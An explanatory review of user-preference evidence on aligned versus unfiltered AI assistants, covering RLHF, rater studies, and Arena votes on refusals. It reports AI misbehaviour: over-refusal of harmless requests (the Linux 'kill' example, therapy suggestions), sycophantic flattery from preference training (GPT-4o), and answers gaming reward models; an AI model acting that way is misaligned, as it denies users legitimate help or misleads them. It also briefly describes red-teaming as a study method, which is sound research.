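# Do people prefer aligned or unfiltered AI assistants? The evidence from user preference studies

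## What counts as an aligned assistant, an unfiltered one, and a preference

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting what comes next. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models that developers have trained further to answer people's requests. An aligned assistant is one that developers have also trained to follow instructions, be honest and avoid harm. An unfiltered assistant has weak or missing safety training or filters, so it answers requests that mainstream products decline. Developers have long said that people prefer aligned assistants, while critics say that users want unfiltered ones. Both sides cite evidence, but often about different things, because "aligned", "unfiltered" and "prefer" each have more than one meaning.

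### From raw model to assistant

Every assistant starts as a raw model. To make one, developers adjust a neural network's numerical weights until it is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, call the result a "document generator", an apt name because a raw model extends whatever document it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A raw model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, while an assistant replies that the capital is Paris.

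The raw model often has the information. Lambert gave the raw version of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produced "George W. Bush", then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and fragments of a web page. Tülu 3, an assistant of the same size, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

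Instruction training accounts for most of that change in format. Developers show the model many requests paired with good answers, and it learns to respond to a request instead of extending it. Preference training comes next, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater, a person paid to judge answers, picks the better one.
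3. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, higher for answers that raters would probably choose.
4. The assistant writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the assistant's weights towards the kind that scores well.

OpenAI used this recipe for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reported that raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a raw model more than a hundred times larger. The procedure used less than 2% as much computing power and data as the original text-prediction training. That share has since grown, largely because developers now add long rounds of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

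The reward model is the weak point because it only approximates what people want. An assistant trained hard enough for high scores will produce answers that score well without being better. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding replies that are unhelpful.

Safety training uses the same methods with different data. Developers add requests that the model should decline, and their guidelines set how much weight safety gets relative to everything else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes training towards the values in a written constitution, and mentions crowd workers who help with "preference selection" and safety testing. Too much weight on safety can lead to over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests. In Lambert's example, a user asks how to "kill" a Linux process, the ordinary term for stopping a program, and the assistant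 declines to help harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Lambert attributes such failures partly to how companies deployed their models, for instance with hidden instructions before the conversation, and says that over-refusal has become less common.

### Filters, and assistants without them

Some refusals come from separate filters that companies place around the product to catch risky prompts and answers, rather than from the assistant's own weights. OpenAI's *path to astra* lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers that monitor the whole system, and later detection of abuse as separate layers. Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has extra cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

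These filters also make mistakes. When Anthropic launched an earlier version in June 2026, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that a different model would answer queries on some topics. The safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes caught harmless requests. Users who are refused usually can't tell which layer produced the refusal, and neither can researchers who compare two finished products. It is therefore risky to treat a preference between products as a judgment of how the models were trained.

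A developer can make an unfiltered assistant by training a model only lightly, or by training it to be helpful but not to refuse requests. Anthropic's system card mentions a "helpful-only" version of its model with no safeguards. Outsiders can also make one by altering a model after its developer publishes the weights. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

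Nearly all of these are still assistants, in that they answer requests. A raw model does not reliably do that. It is "unfiltered" only in the sense that nobody has taught it to decline anything, so evidence that people dislike raw models has little bearing on whether they would like an uncensored assistant.

### Three comparisons behind one question

Comparing aligned and unfiltered assistants can mean comparing a model that has had alignment training with one that hasn't, an answer that refuses a request with one that complies, or a candid answer with a flattering one. The same person can prefer the aligned option in one of these comparisons and the unfiltered option in another.

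If a job seeker pastes in a cover letter and asks whether it is ready to send, a raw model may continue with a second cover letter or with what looks like a forum thread about job hunting. A trained assistant comments on the letter. Almost everyone would choose the assistant here because it did what was asked, not because of its guardrails (the rules, training and filters that limit what an assistant will say or do).

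That evening the job seeker is locked out and asks how to open a front-door lock without the key. The aligned assistant refuses because the advice could help a burglar, while the unfiltered one explains how. The job seeker will probably prefer the unfiltered assistant this time, despite having picked the aligned one that morning. A neighbour who recently had a break-in might prefer the refusal.

A study's results also depend on how it categorizes responses. An assistant might respond to the lock prompt by describing in general terms how locks work and suggesting a locksmith, without refusing or giving usable steps. This is partial compliance, and whether a study counts it as a refusal or an answer can change the result. Reasons for refusing differ too. "I won't help with that" is an ethical refusal if the grounds are moral, legal or safety-related. "I can't see your door, so I don't know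 what lock it has" is a technical refusal, and users' annoyance at it is not evidence of their attitude to safety rules.

Two trained assistants could also respond differently to the cover letter without either refusing to help. One might call the letter excellent and say to send it, while the other points out that the second paragraph names the wrong employer. An applicant who hasn't noticed the error may well prefer the praise, and the aligned assistant would then lose again, this time because it was honest.

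This last comparison is awkward for anyone who treats alignment training and alignment as the same thing, because preference training can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree more than is warranted. If raters give too much credit to warm and confident answers, the reward model learns to do so too, and training then pushes the assistant toward such answers. Lambert's example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. When a user claimed to feel like both a "god" and a "prophet", the model called this "incredibly powerful". A high rating for a trained model may therefore partly reflect flattery produced by the training.

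Developers' own data mix helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together. Raters for InstructGPT had to consider all three, but training combined their feedback into a single reward signal, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out. Nobody can tell from that signal whether raters preferred an answer because it was useful, true or safe.

### How a choice becomes a number

Most of the evidence comes from pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. The method is popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Paid raters compare answers in special software. ChatGPT has shown ordinary users two answers side by side and asked them to choose. Arena, a public website, lets visitors compare answers from anonymous models or call a tie. Some research teams have used a scale with an even number of points,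 which forces a choice, and others have used a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Even when raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, developers usually keep only which answer they preferred. Meta used the strength of preference to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

The simplest summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which an answer or a model comes out on top, but it depends on how the analyst counts ties. If assistant A wins 50 comparisons out of 100, loses 30 and ties 20, its win rate is 50% when ties count as non-wins, 60% when each tie counts as half a win, and 62.5% when ties are excluded. All three methods are legitimate, so a reported win rate means little unless the reader knows which one the study used.

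To rank many models, or to train a reward model, researchers turn win rates into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes, in the words of *Users as Annotators* (2025), that each item has an intrinsic, latent "strength". If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where exp(a) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. Take a = 2 and b = 1. Then exp(a) is about 7.39 and exp(b) about 2.72, and 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) gives 0.73. The model predicts that people will choose A in about 73% of comparisons. Scores of 12 and 11 would give exactly the same prediction, because only the gap between the two matters. A score on its own therefore carries no information about whether an answer is any good. Two poor answers can sit a point apart as easily as two excellent ones.

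The formula also predicts preferences between assistants that nobody has compared directly. Suppose people have compared A with B and B with a third assistant, C, but not A with C. If C has a score of 0, then B should beat C 73% of the time and A should beat C 88% of the time. This assumes that preferences are consistent across pairs, but people might prefer A to B for its tone, B to C for its accuracy, and C to A because A refused.

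The scores come from running the formula backwards, starting from people's choices. For a reward model, a and b are the scores it gives two answers, and training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the rater's choice. If a = 2 and b = 1, the penalty is about 0.31 when the rater chose A and about 1.31 when the rater chose B. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total penalty over all comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that where people disagree, the result is a pooled score, not a neutral "human preference".

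Even before any formula is applied, the data leave out why a person chose one answer over another, how much they cared, and whether they were expressing a personal taste or a view of what is good for everybody. The chosen answer may also be wrong, just less so than the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text, describes such choices as judgments made under instructions and time pressure, and warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. According to Lambert, users can also think a model is less intelligent if it replies too fast.

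### What people say, what they choose, and who they are

Economists separate stated preference, what people say they want when asked in general, from revealed preference, what their choices suggest they want. The job seeker may say "I want honest feedback" and then pick the assistant that praised the letter. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses this distinction to study language models. It notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and socially desirable answers, while revealed preferences come from behaviour under real constraints and trade-offs.

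What people choose is not always a better guide to their preferences than what they say. The applicant who chose the praise did not know about the wrong employer's name, and might later regret the choice. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares written instructions with past choices as ways to instruct an AI agent that decides on a person's behalf. It also observes that written instructions can in principle be as precise as the writer likes, whereas a limited number of past choices typically cannot determine a preference exactly. But to write precise instructions, people have to know what they want and be able to put it into words.

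Surveys collect stated preferences. PRISM, a survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries, asked participants to describe in two to five sentences how an AI model should behave. The answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read them as "top of mind" views rather than considered ones. Ratings, votes and usage count as revealed preferences, and so do less deliberate signals such as asking for a new answer, closing the tab or typing an angry message.

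A paid rater's choice doesn't fit this scheme well. Raters follow written instructions, and if those instructions say to mark down harmful answers, a rater who gets the lock prompt may choose the refusal regardless of what they would want if locked out of their own home. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow the instructions or their own values. End users have a stake in the answer because they use an assistant for their own purposes, but they are self-selected, because people who quit a product over its refusals no longer rate it. The general public also includes people who have never used a chatbot but may care whether it explains lock-picking to strangers.

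Findings about one of these groups may not apply to the others. InstructGPT had about 40 raters, most of them English speakers (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). OpenAI said in 2022 that it had trained the model to match the preferences of those raters, the researchers who instructed them and, to some extent, its customers, and that a broader group might not share them.

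## How laboratories' paid raters came to favour trained models

The claim that people prefer aligned assistants goes back to three papers from 2022, one by OpenAI and two by Anthropic. Both companies paid people to compare answers because they needed the comparisons as training data. Paid raters then judged the finished models and preferred them to models without this training. How much these results show about guardrails depends on what the raters saw and what the companies had told them to look for.

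### How the companies collected ratings

OpenAI found its 40 or so raters through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the screening test in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI chose raters partly for how closely they agreed with its own researchers, looking for about 75% agreement on the flags and rankings. It also looked for a score of about 6 out of 7 on the written replies.

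Anthropic screened its raters less than OpenAI did. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited American workers on Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and favoured those who wrote well and held varied conversations with the model. They checked agreement only afterwards, and found that researchers and raters picked the same answer about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second OpenAI group, who had neither taken the screening test nor supplied training data, agreed 77.3% of the time.

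OpenAI took most of the prompts for its ratings from customers who were trying early versions of InstructGPT on a test page, with a limit of 200 per customer. Of these prompts, 45.6% asked the model to write something, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% asked for ideas. More than 96% were in English. Anthropic's raters wrote their own prompts in open-ended conversations with the model.

The model then produced more than one answer to each prompt. OpenAI's raters saw four to nine. Anthropic's raters saw two at each turn, and the conversation continued from the one they chose.

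While collecting training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluations, it told them instead that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more in most tasks. Raters could still prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were not high, as they are in medical advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant".

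Anthropic mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. But it told them that "lying isn't helpful" and, in its longer instructions for the helpfulness task, that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. Even the helpfulness ratings may therefore reflect the company's view of when to refuse.

OpenAI's raters then gave each answer a mark from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as ignoring the instruction, and ranked all the answers from best to worst. Ranking gets comparisons efficiently, because four ranked answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36. To save money, OpenAI had only one rater judge most comparisons. Anthropic's raters picked one of their two answers and marked how strongly they preferred it.

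In the last step, the laboratories train the reward model on the raters' choices. OpenAI dropped ties. Anthropic dropped every comparison in which the rater had marked the weakest possible preference, and weighted the rest equally. The training data therefore excluded comparisons in which the rater thought the two answers were about equally good.

### The small model that beat the big one

In OpenAI's best-known result, an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) beat the raw model GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The chart behind this result shows how often each model beat a common opponent, a 175-billion-parameter model that had learned only from written examples of good answers. Ouyang and colleagues also compared models of equal size directly, and raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, plus or minus 3 points.

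InstructGPT's 85% win rate was against GPT-3 given only the customer's request. The researchers also tested GPT-3 with a prompt placed before each request to make it behave like an assistant. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best prompt, and the reward model's scores decided the winner. Against this version of GPT-3, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71%, give or take 4 points. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the gap between the two models shrank from about 1.7 to about 0.9, so a good prompt closed about half of it without any extra training.

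The second group of raters, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first group, which suggests that the model had not simply learned the first group's tastes. The results also changed little when the researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself. This addressed the objection that the original prompts put GPT-3 at a disadvantage because customers had written them for a model that follows instructions.

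Raters also preferred InstructGPT to two versions of GPT-3 that had been trained to follow instructions using public collections of language tasks. They chose InstructGPT in 78% of comparisons with the version trained on the FLAN collection and 79% with the version trained on T0. Teaching a model to respond to instructions was therefore not enough on its own to match InstructGPT. The researchers attributed the gap to the public collections, which contain mostly tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and short factual questions. These made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

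The tick-boxes give some idea of what raters liked. InstructGPT was more likely than GPT-3 to attempt the right task and keep to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. In tasks like summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters ticked the boxes for violence, sexual content and harmful advice too rarely to show a reliable difference between the models, so such content can't explain most of InstructGPT's 85% win rate.

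OpenAI also hadn't trained InstructGPT to refuse. It usually complied with harmful requests, which Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps its greatest limitation. In a test of toxic language, it wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, about as much when the prompt didn't mention respect, and much more when the prompt asked for toxicity. By the definition used here, InstructGPT was closer to an unfiltered assistant than to a guarded one, even though raters' preference for it is the most famous evidence that people prefer aligned models.

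OpenAI was open about the limits of this result, and careful summaries still mention them. Türkoğlu, summarising the result for engineers, adds that matching human preferences does not establish truthfulness or safety. The result is misread when somebody shortens "raters preferred a model that follows instructions" to "people prefer aligned AI" and a reader takes "aligned" to include refusals.

### Helpful only, or helpful and harmless

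Anthropic's first study addresses guardrails much more directly, because it collected ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, raters asked the model for help with any text-based task and chose the better answer. For harmlessness, they tried to make the model misbehave (known as red-teaming), for instance by getting it to help plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer. The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 from red-teaming. Later batches added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 from red-teaming.

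Bai and colleagues trained one kind of model on the helpfulness data alone and another on both sets. They then had raters chat with two models at once and choose between their answers, leaving out any comparison in which the rater was unsure. They turned the win rates into Elo scores, a scale borrowed from chess. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model in different units:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

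A 100-point lead means a win rate of 64%, and a 200-point lead means 76%. The paper charts the scores without listing them, but their order is clear. Raters preferred the helpful-only model when they judged only helpfulness, but the model trained on both sets scored much higher when they judged harmlessness.

The reward models show that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict sharply. A model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at predicting which answer raters would call less harmful. That makes sense, because the more helpful answer to a request for a robbery plan is the better plan. A model trained only on red-teaming data also did much worse than chance at predicting the more helpful answer.

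Raters in the helpfulness test were asking for ordinary assistance, so their preference doesn't show that they wanted an assistant without guardrails. They probably disliked the other model more for its excessive caution than for refusing to help with crime. Bai and colleagues trace part of that caution to their own method. Red-teaming raters always picked the worse answer, so the data showed the model what to avoid but never what a good response to a harmful request looks like. "I can't answer that" scores very well under this scheme and is easy to learn. Some early versions recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Anthropic partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in training.

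The conflict also shrank as models grew. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times its normal weight, their smallest reward model became 7.4% less accurate on helpfulness, and their largest only 1.5%. They still expected some of the conflict to be real.

A smaller test in the same paper gave the opposite result. Anthropic hired professional writers to write high-quality conversations, and asked raters to compare the writers' answers with those of both models. Raters preferred the helpful-and-harmless model to the writers 56% of the time, and the helpful-only model 51% of the time. The researchers attributed the reversal to the writers' prompts, which differed from what raters usually asked and included a lot of "softball questions". The five-point difference is weak evidence, but harmlessness training may not have made the model less appealing to raters on easy everyday requests.

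### Two ways of saying no

In Anthropic's second paper, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to get rid of the curt refusals. They started with a helpful-only model and gave it requests designed to provoke harmful answers. In their example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model suggests an app for it. The researchers then asked the model to criticise its answer and rewrite it. The new version called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it.

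"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022) describes how Anthropic trained a new model on answers that another model had rewritten to be less harmful. An AI model then compared pairs of answers using 16 written principles, and its choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness. Human raters still supplied the helpfulness data. The finished model declined harmful requests but almost always explained why, while the earlier helpful-and-harmless model often used stock phrases.

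Anthropic collected 10,274 human judgments of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness to compare 24 versions of its models. The new model scored as significantly more harmless than the evasive one without losing much helpfulness. But Anthropic had told raters to choose the less evasive answer whenever both were equally harmless. The result therefore partly reflects that instruction, and is not clear evidence that raters preferred refusals that come with an explanation.

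The new instruction also seems to have narrowed the helpful-and-harmless model's lead over the helpful-only model on harmlessness. That lead was large in Anthropic's first study but much smaller in the second, where the helpful-and-harmless model saw its score fall late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive and that raters, following the instruction, marked it down.

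A separate measure supports the researchers. They used a language model, trained on people's ratings, to grade how harmful each answer was on a scale from 0 to 4. By that measure, the evasive model kept getting less harmful, so the raters' "harmlessness" score had become partly a measure of politeness.

Anthropic had also switched to another company's raters and improved the underlying models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. But one added sentence may have removed much of the apparent advantage of a safety-trained model without any change in what people wanted from an assistant, which is a good reason to read the instructions before the scores.

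### Whether any of these studies isolates filtering

A clean test would give the same requests to the same model with and without safety training, then ask people who wanted the answers for themselves which they preferred. None of the three papers does all of this.

OpenAI's study compares a model that does what people ask with one that often doesn't, and neither had learned to refuse. Its results support preference training as a way to make a raw model useful. Anthropic similarly concluded from its first study that there is "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment". That is fair for raw models, but not for uncensored assistants. *Constitutional AI* mainly compares two models that both refuse, so its results are better evidence of how a model should refuse than of whether it should.

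Anthropic also compared its helpful-only model with its helpful-and-harmless one. The two were the same size and had the same kind of training, and differed mainly in whether they had learned from the red-teaming data. This is the only one of the 2022 comparisons that comes close to isolating the effect of safety training. Raters preferred the model without safety training when they judged helpfulness and the model with it when they judged harm, but Anthropic did not ask them which they preferred overall.

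An overall verdict would also depend on the mix of requests. In a hypothetical example, the helpful-only model wins 55% of comparisons on ordinary requests but only 20% on harmful ones. If 5% of requests are harmful, it wins about 53% overall. If 30% are harmful, it wins about 45%. The two models tie when one request in seven is harmful. A developer's choice of test prompts can therefore determine which model "people prefer", even if the developer doesn't intend it and the raters' preferences stay the same.

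Red-teaming raters were also role-playing. Someone paid to ask for a bank robbery plan has no use for one and loses nothing if the model refuses. The harmlessness scores show that raters could recognise harmful answers when asked to look for them, but not how people feel about a refusal when they wanted the answer.

### Raters and safety since 2025

By 2025, the interesting comparisons no longer included raw models, and OpenAI was testing one kind of safety training against another. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI changed its older method, which taught a model to decide whether a request was acceptable and then comply or refuse. Safe-completion training focuses on whether the answer is safe, so the model can give whatever help it can without causing harm. For the front-door lock, that could mean complying in part.

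OpenAI had external reviewers compare the new approach with o3, an earlier model. Reviewers preferred the new approach on helpfulness, with a win rate of 0.56, and by a wider margin when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. Safety scores also improved, especially for the most severe failures. OpenAI describes the reviewers as a diverse group who applied their own values, which makes this better evidence than a test in which the company tells raters what to prefer.

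Reviewers liked a safety-trained model better when it refused less bluntly and helped more. This fits Anthropic's 2022 finding that raters like a model less when it is clumsily cautious. But both models in the comparison had safety training, so the result can't show whether the same reviewers would have liked a model without it even more. That could be tested, because the helpful-only model in Anthropic's 2026 system card is much like the one its raters compared in 2022.

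*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) tested the reverse question, whether a preferred answer is likely to be a safe one, using 5,168 comparisons of answers to clinical questions. Clinicians also rated each answer's safety. The preferred answer was no better than the rejected one on harmlessness in 46.0% of cases. Across the individual safety criteria, this figure ranged from 39.0% to 46.0%, and in 19.8% of cases the preferred answer was no better on any of them. The paper concludes that preference is a poor stand-in for clinical safety.

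That is a fair warning to anyone who uses preference as a safety test, but raters chose the less safe answer more rarely than the title suggests. The 46.0% includes ties. The preferred answer was less safe in only 4.0% of cases, equally safe in about 42%, and safer in the remaining 54%. When the two answers differed in harmlessness, raters preferred the safer one about 93% of the time.

Even this may overstate how much the raters weighed safety, because the same clinicians chose between the answers and rated their safety, and someone who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything. They are also experts judging medical advice, where a dangerous answer is a bad one, whereas in the lock example the dangerous answer can also be the useful one.

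## What votes on public comparison sites say about refusals

Visitors to the comparison site Arena (launched in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later called LMArena) write their own prompts and decide for themselves which answer is better, whereas paid raters follow a company's instructions and mostly have no use for the answers they judge. When one model refuses a request on ethical grounds and the other answers it, visitors almost never vote for the refusal. But refusals are rare enough that this has little effect on most models' rankings.

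### From a vote to a ranking

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where a visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can keep chatting with both models before voting for one of them or, if neither stands out, pressing "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, so nobody can vote for a favourite brand. The operators also drop conversations that mention a model or its maker. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes, and 77% of the conversations were in English.

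The site turns these votes into Bradley-Terry scores. It more often shows pairs of models for which extra votes would most reduce uncertainty, then reweights the votes so that the pairs shown most often don't dominate the scores. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose margins of error lie entirely above its own. If the margins of the top three models all overlap, all three rank first.

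The ranking combines votes on every kind of request. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 3% of requests as unsafe, so most votes have nothing to do with guardrails. To learn about refusals, a researcher has to separate out the votes that involve them.

### How five kinds of answer fare

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used a public set of 57,477 Arena comparisons but kept only the 49,938 that consisted of a single prompt and two answers. In a longer conversation, the voter may be reacting to a follow-up question or to an attempt to persuade the model to change its answer.

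That left almost 100,000 answers, too many to read. Pasch took answers from pairs in which at least one contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and labelled 3,500 by hand. Pasch used these to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It correctly classified about 88% of the labelled answers held back for testing.

The classifier separated ethical refusals from technical ones, and both from disclaimers, in which the model states a reservation but still attempts the task. In one of Pasch's examples of an ethical disclaimer, the model says it doesn't encourage gambling and then gives the betting formula the user wanted.

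| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.16% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.24% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.74% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.66% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Technical refusal | 3.21% | 16% | 46% | 39% |

These win rates count ties as non-wins. Without the ties, ethical refusals won about 14% of comparisons and normal answers about 52%, so the gap doesn't depend on counting ties this way.

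The refusals in the table were sometimes matched against other refusals, which raised their win rates. Against normal answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%. Ethical disclaimers did better, winning 27% of the time against normal answers. Voters seem to tolerate a warning as long as the response goes on to help.

Pasch then estimated the penalty with a regression, a statistical method that separates the effects of several factors. It controlled for which two models were competing, what type of answer the opponent gave, how long both answers were and how closely they matched the wording of the prompt. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points and raised the chance of losing by 32. The chance of a tie must have risen by the remaining 5.5 points, because the three changes have to sum to zero, though the paper prints 0.5. Technical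 refusals lowered the chance of winning by 21.4 points, technical disclaimers by 9.8 and ethical disclaimers by 7.3.

The 37.5-point penalty is larger than the 28-point gap in the table, probably because prompts that make one model refuse often make the other refuse too. A model that answered such a prompt would win more often than usual, so refusing lowers its win rate more. The classifier's mistakes, however, probably make refusals look more popular than they are, because a normal answer mislabelled as a refusal still wins as often as a normal answer.

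It is less clear why ethical refusals do so much worse than technical ones. Pasch suggests that voters find them moralising or patronising. The other model's answer may also matter. If someone asks for today's gold price and one model says it has no live data, the other may have invented a figure, and some voters will notice. When one model refuses on ethical grounds, the other often gives the user what they asked for. Voters don't give reasons, so their votes can't be used to separate the two explanations.

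### Ties and rejections

Ethical refusals tied 41% of the time, but this doesn't necessarily mean voters tolerated them, because Pasch's ties very likely include votes that both answers were bad. The site has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", and Pasch's data have only one category. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, counted the buttons separately in about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that 18.7% were "tie" and 17.0% were "both are bad". Pasch's 31% tie rate for normal answers is much closer to the sum of those two, 35.7%, than to either one.

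Pasch's data counts both "tie" and "both are bad" votes as ties, so it doesn't show whether a voter approved of two refusals. If two models both decline to help with a burglary, one voter might press "tie" because they think both did the right thing, while another who wanted the instructions might press "both are bad". Ties were most common, at 51%, on requests the moderation tool had flagged as illicit, where both models were most likely to refuse.

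Voters' standards also changed. When Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 points a month. It also rose within individual voters, and changes in the prompts did not explain the increase. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Votes that pick a winner are therefore more comparable across years than "both are bad" votes, which is a reason to put more weight on the wins and losses in Pasch's data than on the ties.

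### Which refusals voters mind most

Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool to see whether people accept refusals of plainly harmful requests. The tool flagged only 30% of the prompts, and the rest included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of comparisons and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%.

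Voters are therefore a little more forgiving when the tool also flags a problem, but even then, a refusal lost about four times as often as it won. This is less surprising given that refusals on Arena are judged by the people who wrote the requests, not by those the answers might harm. The voters either wanted the answer or wanted to see whether the model would give it.

The breakdown by type of harm is less reliable. The paper reports the same win, loss and tie rates for sexual prompts (42 cases) as for violent ones (234 cases), and two categories of illicit prompts also have the same rates as each other. These matches may be due to a copying error, and some categories have very few cases.

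Longer ethical refusals won more often, with a win rate 9 points higher for each standard deviation of length. Refusals that stuck more closely to the subject of the prompt also did slightly better, by 1.6 points per standard deviation. Anthropic's 2022 raters had favoured refusals with explanations, but Anthropic had told them to prefer less evasive answers. Arena's voters had no such instruction, so their votes are better evidence that people prefer an explained refusal to a curt one. This is still only a correlation, because models may write longer refusals to some kinds of request than to others.

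### Why a disliked refusal barely moves a ranking

A penalty of 37.5 points sounds ruinous, but a model pays it only when it refuses. The cost to its overall win rate is roughly

cost = share of answers that are ethical refusals × penalty per refusal

In Pasch's data, that is 0.0266 × 37.5, or about 1 point. A model that refused 10% of requests would lose 3.75 points.

For two otherwise equal models, a difference of 1 percentage point in win rate equals about 7 points on the Elo scale, and a difference of 3.75 percentage points equals about 26. Chen and colleagues found that the average rating of the models on Arena rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024, about 16 a month. At that pace, general progress made up for the typical rating loss from refusing in less than two weeks. A model can therefore rank near the top of the site even if voters reject nearly every ethical refusal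 it makes.

This estimate is rough. A model that refuses 10% of requests is probably refusing many harmless ones, which voters penalize more heavily. But rankings are relative, so a model loses ground only to the extent that it refuses more than its rivals.

Refusals were also rare in ordinary chats with models of that period. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found them in around 2.5% of answers in one large collection of conversations from the group that ran Arena, and in under 1% in another, WildChat. They were about equally common whether users responded with praise, complaints or neither, and people mostly complained about bad answers rather than refusals.

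### Newer votes

Pasch's comparisons involve models from 2023 and early 2024. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses two later releases of Arena votes, which include models as recent as Meta's Llama 4, from April 2025. The researchers trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, rather than deciding in advance what to look for. They then had a language model describe each difference in words and estimated how much each one changed the win rate, holding the difference in length constant.

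Refusing the user's request had the largest effect, lowering the win rate by 31 points. Headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. Avoiding sexual descriptions or intimate roleplay lowered it by 14, even after the researchers removed every pair in which a model explicitly refused. Voters still clearly disliked refusals, although the 31 points are not directly comparable with Pasch's 37.5, because Movva and colleagues left out ties and questions with a single correct answer, such as those in mathematics and coding.

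The researchers also read the pairs in which the refusal pattern was strongest. In these, one model correctly declined a toxic request while the other often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. This is some evidence against the idea that voters object mainly to needless refusals.

The ratings that Anthropic collected for its 2022 study of helpfulness and harmlessness showed the opposite preference from Arena's votes. Answers that went along with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points. The difference comes at least partly from the task, because Anthropic asked red-teaming raters to pick the more harmful answer, which is recorded as the loser in the data.

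The researchers reversed the votes in which people had chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal, then recalculated the ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Llama 4 Maverick fell five places, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

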